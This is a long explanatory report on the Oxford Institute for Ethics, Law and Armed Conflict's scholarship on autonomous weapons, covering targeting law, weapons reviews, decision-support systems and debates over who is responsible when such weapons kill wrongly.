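# The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict on autonomous weapons and humanitarian law

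## The institute, its scholars and the law they work with

The Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC) is a research institute at the University of Oxford where lawyers, philosophers and scholars of international relations study war and the rules that limit it. Since the early 2010s, a handful of its members have written on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. They ask whether an army can use such a weapon within the law of war, who is responsible when it kills the wrong people, and whether states need a new treaty to govern it.

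ELAC began in 2008 with money from the Oxford Martin School, which funds interdisciplinary research teams at the university. The programme ran until 2013, according to the school's archived project page, *Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict*. The institute was first based in the Department of Politics and International Relations and later moved to the Blavatnik School of Government, Oxford's school of public policy. It still has links with the faculties of law and philosophy, according to the Blavatnik School's *Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict*. Weapons technology is a small part of ELAC's work. ELAC's *About us* describes a remit that ranges from preventing atrocities to peacebuilding and transitional justice.

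In July 2026 ELAC's *Our People* listed two co-directors, the international lawyer Dapo Akande and Janina Dill, a professor of global security, with Federica D'Alessandra as deputy director. Akande founded the institute with David Rodin, who works on the ethics of war, and Jennifer Welsh, a scholar of international relations. On 3 November 2026 the United Nations elected Akande to the International Court of Justice for nine years, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK judge takes on key role in upholding international law* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *UN elects 5 judges to International Court of Justice for 9-year terms* (2026) gives 6 February 2027 as the start of his term. The court's statute bars its judges from other professional occupations, so his co-directorship will probably end, though the government's announcement does not mention it.

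### The scholars

The earliest substantial ELAC text on autonomous weapons is *Robo-Wars* (2014), a policy paper by Alex Leveringhaus and Gilles Giacca. Leveringhaus trained in political philosophy at the London School of Economics. When the paper came out he held a joint post at ELAC and at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, and three Delft researchers advised on the technology. Giacca is an international lawyer whose main post was coordinator of the Oxford Martin Programme on Human Rights for Future Generations (HRFG). The Oxford Faculty of Law's *Policy paper by ELAC and HRFG on Autonomous Weapons* presents the paper as a joint product of the two programmes. The programmes overlapped, as Giacca was also a research associate at ELAC, and Akande, the paper's legal consultant, co-directed both.

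Akande's part in this work is mostly of that kind. He advised on *Robo-Wars*, gave talks with Leveringhaus on drones and autonomous weapons, and supervised the doctorate of Tsvetelina van Benthem, the lawyer who has written most on the subject at ELAC in recent years. Her thesis was about targeting mistakes and weapon malfunctions, and she is mainly concerned with unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the weapon's users did not mean to strike. She was a research officer at ELAC in 2023 and a postdoctoral fellow there by April 2024. She has since become a lecturer in law at the University of Reading, according to its page *Dr Tsvetelina van Benthem*, but she still teaches at Oxford and helps to organise an ELAC project on international law in cyberspace.

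Thomas Simpson is a philosopher at the Blavatnik School and a member of ELAC's steering committee. He works on trust, freedom and the ethics of security technology. His main contribution on autonomous weapons is a paper about responsibility for killings by robots, which he wrote with the philosopher Vincent Müller, who was not at ELAC.

Dill is relevant to this subject mainly as co-director. She is an expert on the legal requirements for military operations, and her research is partly about how international law can serve as an imperfect instrument of morality in war, according to The London Conference's *Dr Janina Dill*. That bears on autonomous weapons, but she does not seem to have published a study of them. *Ethics, Law and Military Technology*, ELAC's short account of its work in this area, names Simpson and Akande.

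None of these people speaks for ELAC as a whole. *Robo-Wars* carries a notice that its views are those of its two authors. Later sections of this report credit each argument to the person who made it.

### The record from 2014 to 2024

The main outputs fit in a short list:

- **December 2014.** The Oxford Martin School released *Robo-Wars*. Leveringhaus discussed it on BBC Radio 4 and the BBC World Service.
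- **2016.** Simpson and Müller's "Just War and Robots' Killings" appeared in *The Philosophical Quarterly*. Palgrave published Leveringhaus's book *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons*, which he had been preparing while at ELAC.
- **June 2022.** Van Benthem contributed a paper on autonomous weapons and unintended engagements to NATO CCDCOE's *2022 14th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2022), held in Tallinn by a NATO-accredited centre for cyber defence.
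- **16 May 2023.** ELAC (2023) held a side event in Geneva, during the international talks on autonomous weapons, with speakers from five delegations.
- **22 June 2023.** Van Benthem, who also submitted written evidence, appeared before the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023).
- **1 December 2023.** The committee's report, *Proceed with Caution*, cited her work, as the Blavatnik School of Government noted. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) followed in February.
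- **2 April 2024.** The international law blog *Opinio Juris* published an essay by van Benthem (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, on how information can prevent unintended engagements.
- **8 April 2024.** Dill moderated a panel, ELAC's *Algorithms of War* (2024), with Simpson among the speakers. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs was co-host.

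This is a small record for a decade, and three people wrote nearly all of it. One could add two earlier book chapters by Leveringhaus and Tjerk de Greef of Delft, one of them a qualified defence of autonomous weapons. One could also add a 2022 Cambridge University Press book by Afonso Seixas-Nunes, a former visiting scholar at ELAC, on the legality of autonomous weapons and accountability for them. ELAC seems to have produced no paper or event devoted to the subject since the April 2024 panel. In December 2026 the three projects featured on its home page were on nuclear deterrence, cyber operations and the protection of civilian infrastructure. ELAC describes its work on autonomous weapons as "early engagement", which is about right.

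### What makes a weapon autonomous

Leveringhaus and Giacca begin with the steps of an attack, which soldiers call the kill chain: observe, orient, decide, enact and assess. A machine can take over some or all of these steps, and the usual terms for the weapons depend on what role the human operator still has.

When the operator is *in the loop*, a person carries out the central steps. The crew of a Reaper drone, for example, watch its video feed from a distant base, judge that a truck is a target and release the missile. When the operator is *on the loop*, the machine carries out the steps itself while a person stands by to override it. A warship's defensive gun might fire at incoming missiles this way, with an officer at a console able to stop it. When the operator is *out of the loop*, nobody stands by to override the machine. An example would be an aircraft that flew into enemy territory,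 found radar stations and bombed them unsupervised.

Leveringhaus and Giacca count both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons as autonomous, since neither needs an operator's help to attack. Van Benthem similarly defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Neither definition settles every case. Samsung's SGR-A1, a sentry robot that South Korea placed in the demilitarised zone on its northern border, has two machine guns and can track targets up to 2.5 kilometres away. In 2014 operators controlled it remotely, but in principle it could identify and target people without them. A change in how soldiers used it could therefore move it from one category to another.

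Leveringhaus and Giacca raise a further difficulty with proposals for a ban. Available definitions of autonomy also fit many automated systems, such as missile defences, that armies have used for years and few people find objectionable. A state that wants to keep its missile defences so has a reason to prefer a narrow definition, and arguments about wording are often about which weapons a new rule would cover.

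Some of the military software that now attracts most concern falls outside the definition. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but people make the decision. It might search drone footage and intercepted calls and produce a list of suspected command posts for an officer to approve. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes militaries around the world rapidly bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh harm to civilians. States discussed these systems at informal UN exchanges in June 2026. Marta Bo of the Asser Institute (2026), a Dutch centre for international law, welcomed the fact that the conversation had broadened beyond autonomous weapons. Nearly all of ELAC's work predates that shift.

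### The rules on attacks and weapons

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight. In peacetime, human rights law lets police kill only as a last resort to protect life. Humanitarian law is more permissive and does not forbid killing legitimate targets, provided the attacker follows certain rules. Many of those rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and most of them also bind states outside the treaty as customary law.

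The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects from military targets and to attack only military targets. An artillery crew may shell an enemy barracks but may not aim at the block of flats beside it. A person's status can change, too. A civilian who takes up a rifle and joins the fighting loses protection for as long as he takes part. A soldier who surrenders, or who is too badly wounded to defend himself, gains it, as Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains. (Article 36 is a British campaign group that took its name from the provision on weapons reviews described below.)

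Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a proper military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Suppose that a commander wants to destroy a bridge that carries enemy ammunition. The likely death of one passing driver would probably not rule out the strike. Hitting the bridge while a column of refugees crosses it, just to delay the enemy by an hour, would very likely be excessive. The law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Van Benthem stresses that the attacker's decision is judged on the information reasonably available at the time, not on the result alone.

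Precautions in attack concern how the attacker gets that information and what he does with it. Parties to a conflict must take constant care to spare civilians, and those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. If a source reports that a warehouse holds weapons, a commander with a drone overhead should look at who goes in and out before bombing it. If families turn out to be sheltering there, he has to reconsider the attack. A unit with no drone and no time may be able to do much less, because what is feasible depends on the circumstances and the means at hand.

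Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to each attack. A weapons review comes earlier, when a state develops or buys the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Poisoned ammunition fails the review because any use of it is illegal, while an AK-47 passes even though a soldier can commit a crime with it. Britain reviewed the Reaper drone in this way and concluded that its forces could use it lawfully. Leveringhaus and Giacca hold that the duty binds every state, including those that have not joined the Protocol. This claim depends on their view of customary law, because Article 36 itself addresses only the treaty's parties.

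### The treaty talks and the Red Cross

Governments have argued about autonomous weapons mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. Its members regulate particular weapons by adding protocols to the treaty, such as one agreed in 1995 that bans lasers designed to blind people. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

Since 2017 the members have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts, which meets in Geneva and consists mostly of diplomats, military officers and government lawyers. The group cannot make law, but it can record what states agree on. Its first guiding principle is that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Van Benthem treats this as one of the few points that all states seem to accept. Campaigners and academics hold side events around the sessions, as ELAC did in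 2023.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also based in Geneva, is a humanitarian organisation that visits prisoners of war, helps people caught up in fighting, and promotes and interprets humanitarian law. In 2006 it published a guide to weapons reviews, which Leveringhaus and Giacca quote to explain the purpose of Article 36. Van Benthem cites the ICRC's catalogue of customary rules alongside the treaties, and her wording follows its definition of an autonomous weapon. States do not have to accept the ICRC's reading of the law, but few ignore it.

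## Whether autonomous weapons can follow the rules on targeting

In *Robo-Wars*, Leveringhaus and Giacca conclude that humanitarian law does not forbid autonomous weapons as such, but that an army could lawfully use them in very few settings. The second conclusion depends heavily on what machines could do in 2014, so it needs checking against later work.

### Unlawful by nature or unlawful in use

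Poisoned ammunition, chemical weapons and blinding lasers are unlawful by nature because they injure soldiers more badly than any military purpose requires. A robot that fires ordinary bullets does not cause such injuries, so an autonomous weapon is unlawful on this ground only if it delivers something the law already forbids.

A weapon can also be unlawful because it is indiscriminate by nature. Additional Protocol I prohibits any means of combat that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects he cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Leveringhaus and Giacca give as possible examples long-range missiles with very crude guidance, contagious diseases and anti-personnel mines. They do not include autonomous weapons, although they doubt that machines will be able to tell soldiers from civilians in the foreseeable future. A weapon that an army can use lawfully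 somewhere is not indiscriminate by nature, and on the high seas, in a desert or in outer space there may be no civilians to hit by mistake.

It is a good argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the example of mines, since a minefield in an empty desert may not hurt any civilians either. The difference is probably that a mine stays live for years after the soldiers have gone, whereas an operator can restrict a robot to one valley for one hour. If so, the case for autonomous weapons depends on somebody limiting where and when they operate.

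Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, agrees that these weapons are not unlawful by nature. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), he argues that critics such as Human Rights Watch treat distinction as a test for weapons, when it is a duty of the people who attack. A hand grenade cannot tell a soldier from a child, but nobody thinks that makes grenades unlawful. Van Benthem lists this among the points states now take for granted.

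*Robo-Wars* is less careful on this point, because it requires programmers to make the machine itself able to comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality. Wood thinks a commander may lawfully use a machine that can comply with neither, provided the commander knows its limits and uses it only where those limits do no harm.

### Telling soldiers from civilians

Leveringhaus and Giacca asked how a robot would distinguish a child with a toy gun from a soldier with a machine gun, or a sniper lying on the ground from a wounded man, and whether it could recognise a soldier who wants to surrender. They saw no sign that robots could do these things, even with better software, and put the burden of proof on technologists who thought otherwise. They expected machines to do better with objects that have a clear signature, such as a missile moving at a certain speed.

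This now looks wrong as a forecast about recognition. Wood writes that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, and that some existing systems can recognise people who lay down their arms and raise their hands. His sources on uniforms date from 2016 and 2020, and he gives no error rates from combat, where smoke, mud and deception make recognition harder. Still, there is little reason in 2026 to think that a machine can't recognise a rifle or raised hands.

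Wood's legal points matter more. The Protocol protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so it is up to him to show it, for example with a white flag, and to stop fighting. A machine would not have to read his mind, as critics often assume. A wounded sniper who is still shooting is not protected. The Protocol does protect a man whom the attacker should recognise as too badly hurt to defend himself, but what the attacker should recognise depends on the attacker's position. A soldier clearing a trench can hear the wounded scream, but the law does not expect the same knowledge of a pilot who fires on that trench from a fast jet and cannot hear them.

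If poorer sensors mean a lighter duty, an army could lighten its duties by buying poorer sensors. Wood replies that proportionality will rule out some uses of limited weapons, and that attackers must also choose the means that causes the least harm. But both rules, as worded, protect civilians, so they do little for a wounded soldier.

Leveringhaus and Giacca thought it unlikely that anyone could lawfully use autonomous weapons in conflicts where civilians take up arms and slip in and out of the fighting, though they acknowledge that such civilians are difficult for human soldiers too. Wood suggests that a machine could, like careful soldiers, hold fire until a person points a weapon at someone. He admits that it would miss a lookout, a man phoning in mortar fire or a woman burying a bomb. Treating them all as civilians is probably lawful, but a commander fighting insurgents might find the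 weapon of little use.

People also disagree about how good the machine has to be. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, divide scholars into "techno-pessimists", who think autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with the law, and "techno-optimists", who think they eventually will and that they could make war less violent. Leveringhaus and Giacca want proof that machines can outperform people. General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of Britain's Joint Forces Command, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that people often compare new technology with perfection instead of with current practice, though he too wanted very high standards for lethal force. Humanitarian law does not require a weapon to outperform people before it can be used, though that may be a sensible condition for buying one.

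### Weighing harm to civilians

Leveringhaus and Giacca think proportionality is even harder for a machine. It would have to judge how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a tank or a supply bridge, and how likely a strike on the bridge is to also kill people in the school nearby. They imagine a programmer handling this by assigning values, such as 1.5 units to a civilian life and two to an enemy tank. The robot could then accept one civilian death per tank, but never two, which would come to three units.

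A tank's value depends on the situation. If the army breaks through on another front, destroying this tank may gain it almost nothing, yet the robot still counts the tank as two units and accepts the death. If the same tank is about to overrun a field hospital, two units may be far too low. Also, the legal test is whether the harm is excessive, and subtracting one number from another doesn't determine that.

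This objection was strong against software that follows rules written in advance, but it is weaker against a language model, which needs no table of values and can give a different answer when the description of the battle changes. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, purportedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law. One can still doubt that such a model's answers are good, or that a commander who adopts them has made the judgement the law requires.

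A different reply is that the operator, rather than the machine, could judge proportionality beforehand and program the robot for that one mission, making it something like a very sophisticated guided missile. Leveringhaus and Giacca take this seriously but see two problems. The robot may misidentify its targets and cause harm the operator never weighed. The battlefield also keeps changing, so someone has to keep judging proportionality, which they think calls for direct human supervision. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, still have the second worry, that the judgement made before launch can go out of date over a long mission or in a place where much is moving.

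The law is also unclear about how much a single judgement can cover. If a weapon searches for tanks for six hours and hits nine of them, one assessment before launch may be enough if the whole operation counts as one attack, but the commander seems to need to make nine assessments if each strike is a separate attack. Kwik (2024), in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, notes that many targeting duties apply to each "attack" and that interpretations of the word differ. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) describes his proposed solution as a scaling method for characterising attacks by autonomous weapons.

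*Robo-Wars* limits the lawful use of autonomous weapons to fighting other machines and operating in remote areas. It considers them poorly suited to civil wars and counter-insurgency, partly because a patrol may face a riot one minute and a firefight the next. The police rules that apply to a riot are stricter than the rules for soldiers in a firefight, so a robot would need reprogramming on the spot. The paper suggests either giving the robot the stricter rules throughout or keeping it out of such places.

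They called the scope for lawful use "highly limited", which now looks too narrow. Wood points to the broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Widespread use does not make a weapon lawful, but most of the autonomous weapons Wood surveys attack tanks, ships, aircraft or missiles, which are the easiest targets to recognize.

*Robo-Wars* names distinction and proportionality as the two key principles and discusses precautions in attack only briefly. This is a gap, because many of the practical safeguards are precautions, such as checking the target, choosing a less harmful weapon, and limiting where and for how long the weapon can search.

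### Mistakes, doubt and information

Van Benthem emphasises those safeguards. She is wary of asking in general whether autonomous weapons are lawful. She told the Lords committee in 2023, when she was a doctoral candidate at Oxford, that "autonomy" and "human control" are not terms that feature specifically in the law of armed conflict. The law consists of particular obligations, and she wants lawyers to interpret them one by one.

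Everyone agrees that a state may not use a weapon to kill civilians on purpose. The harder case is an unintended engagement, such as a weapon meant for a barracks that hits a clinic. In *Responsible Deployments of Militarised AI*, an essay she wrote as a postdoctoral fellow at ELAC, van Benthem argues that an accident is neither a justification under humanitarian law nor an excuse under the general law of state responsibility. Her examples are NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the strike on the Kunduz hospital in 2015 and the Kabul drone strike of 2021, which she blames on faulty intelligence, flawed procedures, biased thinking or some mixture of them.

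Whether a mistake of this kind breaks the ban on attacking civilians depends on the state of mind the ban requires. If it covers only intentional attacks, a commander who bombs a wedding believing it is a meeting of fighters does not break it, however careless he was. Van Benthem rejects that reading and sets out two others. On the narrower one, recklessness is enough, meaning that the commander has doubts, perhaps because his sources conflict, and attacks anyway. The broader one also covers negligence, where he had no doubts but the information he had should have given him some. Lord Browne, a member of the committee, asked her why the rule should differ from the law of murder. She answered that the ban binds parties to a conflict and is separate from individual guilt, and that states have agreed on different mental standards for different rules.

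Wood gives the example of an enemy command centre in a city, which usually has between five and ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. He assumes that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can either drop a bomb that will kill everyone in the building or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle, and will probably shoot three to five of the civilians. Wood argues that the attacker must choose the drone because it does less harm. One objection is that the drone singles out cleaners as targets. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent, so only the commander is attacking, and his target is the building.

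That reply is weaker on van Benthem's recklessness reading, because the commander knows that the drone will mistake some civilians for fighters and sends it in anyway. Wood is probably right if the raid counts as a single attack on a building, but if every shot counts as an attack on a person, the commander seems to have accepted attacks on civilians. Still, it would be strange if a law meant to protect civilians made it easier to justify using a bomb than using the drone.

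Under the Protocol, a person also counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt is required. If the slightest uncertainty were enough, soldiers could hardly ever fire at an enemy without a uniform. Van Benthem told the committee that states need to clarify what "doubt" means, and that how an attacker forms it depends on his position and the context. Soldiers can work with a vague standard, but an autonomous weapon may need a number that the law does not supply, because somebody has to program the level of confidence at which it attacks.

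Van Benthem illustrates this with the theatre in Mariupol that Russia bombed in 2022, where Ukrainians had written the word "children" at the front and back entrances. If an autonomous weapon had made the attack, she would want to know whether its sensors detected the word and whether its software could infer anything from it, including that the message might be a ruse. She would also ask what risk of error the programmers had accepted, and whether the weapon could gather more information when it fell short of that standard.

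Her remedy is for the users of an autonomous weapon to know its reliability, its margin of error, the warning signs of a malfunction and how people interact with it, much as we know how air resistance, temperature and the shape of a bullet affect a rifle shot. Weapons reviews should provide some of this information, and armies gain more by carrying out their duty to verify targets. Bulgaria has proposed that reviews check for bias, and that a weapon that learns in the field may need another review. Armies should then apply what they learn from each attack to the next one.

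This is sensible, but it relies on armies to record their failures and report them to the people who launch the weapons. The mental standard also matters. Under a recklessness standard, a commander who knows very little has little reason for doubt. The duty to verify stops him from benefiting from his ignorance, but it requires only feasible checks.

### An illustration: the radar-seeking weapon

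In a hypothetical case, a commander launches a weapon that circles over an area until it detects the signal of an enemy air-defence radar, then dives at the source. It has no camera, and he cannot call it back.

The commander first uses the weapon over an empty desert. *Distinction* is fairly easy to apply there, because an air-defence radar is a military target with a distinctive signal. The danger is that a civilian radar may have a similar signal, and Wood notes that weapons of this type can home in on civilian radar stations. *Precautions* therefore require the commander to check what else transmits in the area, to look for camps or herders in recent images if he can get them, and to limit the weapon's search to the area he has checked. Once he has done this, he expects almost no civilian harm, so the attack easily satisfies *proportionality*.

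If the enemy parks the same radar beside a school, the radar is still a military target and the weapon still identifies it correctly. The rule of distinction therefore allows the attack, but proportionality may not. On a school morning the blast could kill dozens of children, which would be excessive unless the radar were extremely important. On a Sunday night the school may be empty. The weapon detects only the radar's signal, so it cannot detect whether children are there. Under the rule on precautions, the commander should wait for the night if the mission allows it, or use a weapon with a camera or a smaller warhead if one is available.

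Suppose a commander assesses an attack on a radar in the desert, but the enemy moves the radar to a school after the launch and the weapon strikes it there. The commander may have acted lawfully if he had no reason to expect the move. If he knew that the enemy moved its radars every hour and still let the weapon search a district with a school in it, he very likely failed to take proper precautions.

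Finally, suppose the signal came from a civilian weather radar. A commander who had read a report of one nearby and doubted the target, but launched anyway, was reckless. A commander who never opened the report was at most negligent, and he violated the ban on attacking civilian objects only under van Benthem's broader reading. Under either reading, he may have breached the separate duty to verify his target.

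### When a person approves the target

*Robo-Wars* advises designers to use machine autonomy to improve human decisions, not replace them. A decision-support system seems to fit that advice, since a person still decides. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farmer for a fighter may shoot him at once. Blanchard and Bruun point out that when a decision-support system makes the same mistake, the farmer is harmed only if someone believes the output and acts on it.

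The protection therefore depends on the person who approves the target. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Speed is another danger, because an officer with a long queue of recommendations has little time to question any of them. He may end up passively approving what the software proposes, and then the army is in effect using an autonomous weapon. Some weapons are autonomous only in certain modes. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an automatic mode, in which the system does.

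Much of the concern comes from Gaza, where Israel reportedly uses a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to recommend targets, and another called "Where's Daddy?" to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a particular place. Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023 in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. They argue that these systems are increasingly part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Because they rely on reports of how the systems are used, their evidence for the risk is stronger than their evidence about any single strike.

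Neither *Robo-Wars* nor van Benthem's 2024 essay deals with these systems. She came closest when she told the Lords committee that some states would not count nominal human input, perhaps the product of automation bias, as human intervention. Those states would still consider a weapon autonomous even if someone had pressed a button.

Her work on mental standards also applies here, although she wrote it about autonomous weapons. An officer who doubts a recommendation and approves it anyway is reckless. But if he trusts the software completely, he has no doubts, so his trust may protect him under a recklessness standard from a finding that he violated the ban on attacking civilians. His trust would not protect him under a negligence standard if the information in front of him should have made him hesitate.

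Weapons reviews may not catch the problem earlier. An autonomous weapon clearly needs a review under Article 36, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear that targeting software does. The ICRC holds that such software needs one when it is built into a weapon or influences how soldiers use weapons.

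## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

If a soldier shoots a prisoner, it is clear whom to put on trial. In 2007 Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argued that an autonomous weapon could do the same, and there would be nobody to try. Simpson, Müller and Leveringhaus all reply to him in different ways.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned and the orders were clear. The machine knows that the soldiers have surrendered and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument that nobody can justly face it here goes roughly like this:

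1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, its programmers are not responsible when it kills wrongly.
3. The commander who sent it is not responsible either.
4. Neither is the weapon.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. Therefore an army may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise by saying that we treat enemies like vermin if we kill them and nobody answers for it. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. Armies would also probably behave worse if nobody could be prosecuted. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is at fault for a death, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths.

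The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes picks the wrong target, in which case the buyer takes on the risk. More importantly, if the weapon learns from experience, the programmers can neither predict nor control what it later does. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. A commander is responsible when an artillery shell lands off target, because he accepted that risk when he fired. But Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame him if the weapon, unlike a shell, makes its own choices and his orders only influence them.

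We can hold the machine itself responsible only if we can punish it, and punishment requires suffering. It would have to suffer in such a way that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and there would be little point in sending it to die instead of a soldier.

Sparrow's closest comparison is to child soldiers, who are old enough to act on their own but too young to be held responsible for what they do. He considers whether an army could simply declare the commander responsible for whatever the robot does, but thinks this would only replace an injustice to the victims with an injustice to the officer.

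Sparrow's argument does not cover all autonomous weapons. He accepts that those of 2007 were similar to other long-range weapons and that the officers who used them could be held responsible. The same is probably true of a weapon that circles until it finds a radar, because people programmed it to look for radars, even if nobody can predict which one it will hit.

However, Sparrow saw that keeping a person in charge of the final decision would not remove the problem. He described a fighter pilot whose display labels other aircraft as friend or foe. If the software mislabels an aircraft and the pilot fires on it, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible. The same is true of an officer who approves targets from a decision-support system.

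### Simpson and Müller on negligence and tolerance

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's third premise for the nearly human machines he has in mind. For simpler machines, they accept that some killings will be nobody's fault but deny that this makes the weapons impermissible.

They agree that an agent can be too independent for others to be responsible for its actions, yet too immature to be responsible itself. Their example is the 1993 murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But they think Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those child soldiers carried out, as are his adult lieutenants.

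Simpson and Müller argue that the evil of Kony's campaign is not the only reason we blame him. Giving children the tools even for a legitimate task is negligent if the task takes skill and moral judgement. Someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is to blame for the crash, even if the learner was almost competent. Likewise, those who send out a nearly autonomous robot are responsible for its unjust killings. These people will usually include senior officers and politicians.

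This is a good reply to Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the commander chose to send the robot even though he could not control what it did. But the reply works only if sending the robot was negligent. If years of testing show that a robot almost never attacks the wrong people, sending it may not be negligent, even though it could still kill a farmer.

For such cases Simpson and Müller use a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability a system ought to have. Whoever sets it has to weigh the system's value, the cost of building it, the harm its failures are expected to cause and who will suffer that harm. A bridge's tolerance level, for example, might require it to last 100 years in temperatures from −20 to +50 °C and carry vehicles of up to five tonnes.

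If the bridge collapses, the tolerance level helps show who is to blame. A driver who takes a seven-tonne lorry across is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and the inspector who passed the work probably is too. If the engineer met a legal standard that was too lax, and had no reason to know it, the responsibility is public. But if the bridge falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, because making every bridge strong enough for such floods would use money that could do more good elsewhere.

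With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product met its standard. Simpson and Müller imagine a malaria drug that must not cause hallucinations in more than one patient in 1,000. If one patient, Andy, hallucinates, we can't tell whether the drug met that standard without knowing how many other people took it and how many of them hallucinated. The company is still *responsible* for what happened to Andy, because it sold a drug it knew could do this, and it may owe him compensation. But if the drug met the standard, the company is not *blameworthy*, since nobody required it to do better.

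Responsibility for autonomous weapons would work the same way. Public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it was approved for. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Some civilians might still die even if everyone did their duty, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths.

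### An illustration: five wrongful strikes in a thousand

Suppose a regulator approves a weapon for attacking armoured vehicles in open country, on condition that at most one strike in 1,000 is wrongful. Five of its first 1,000 strikes are wrongful.

If it had made only one, then on Simpson and Müller's account nobody would be to blame, provided the limit was defensible and everyone had followed the rules. The army would presumably still be responsible in the way the drug company is, and might owe the victim's family compensation.

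If there are five wrongful strikes in 1,000, the first step is to check whether chance could explain them. If the weapon's true error rate were exactly one in 1,000, and the errors were independent of each other, it would make two or more errors in 1,000 strikes about 26% of the time, so a second wrongful strike would be only weak evidence of a higher rate. It would make five or more only about 0.4% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the four errors beyond the expected one.

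Responsibility for the excess wrongful strikes depends on what caused them. If the manufacturer skipped tests, its engineers are to blame. If commanders sent the weapon into towns, they are to blame for the wrongful strikes there. The regulator is to blame if it approved the weapon after trials in a desert with no civilian lorries. By the fourth wrongful strike, whoever was receiving the reports and kept using the weapon should share the blame.

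But nobody can say which of the five strikes was the permitted one. If the weapon's true rate was five in 1,000 because of poor engineering, each family could be told that there was a four in five chance that a weapon of the approved standard would have spared their relative. Sparrow thinks families deserve to know who was responsible and why, and this probability doesn't tell them much about either. Simpson and Müller could reply that Andy is in the same position, but a patient takes the drug for his own benefit, while the people under the weapon's flight path never agreed to the risk.

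### Who bears the risk

This is why Simpson and Müller think the real moral test is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. Suppose country B sends robots to fight in country A. B's soldiers are safe at home, while A's civilians face a new danger they did not consent to. B seems to have protected its soldiers by shifting their risk onto A's civilians. If so, perhaps B is to blame for every civilian a robot kills.

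They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show what would be wrong with that. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so we expect 40 deaths. One policy cuts everyone's risk to 1 in a million, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk for 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raises it for the remaining million to 1 in 100,000. That leaves only 11 expected deaths, but it seems wrong to put the million in greater danger for the sake of everyone else.

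Simpson and Müller reply that robots need not be like this second policy. A's civilians are already at risk from B's human soldiers. If a force that includes robots is less likely to kill those civilians unjustly than an all-human force, the robots make them safer too. Similarly, villagers below a new dam face a new danger, that the dam will break, but they are better off if their overall risk of drowning falls. B's soldiers gain more than A's civilians do, but Simpson and Müller think it would be perverse to refuse both groups an improvement because it is unequal.

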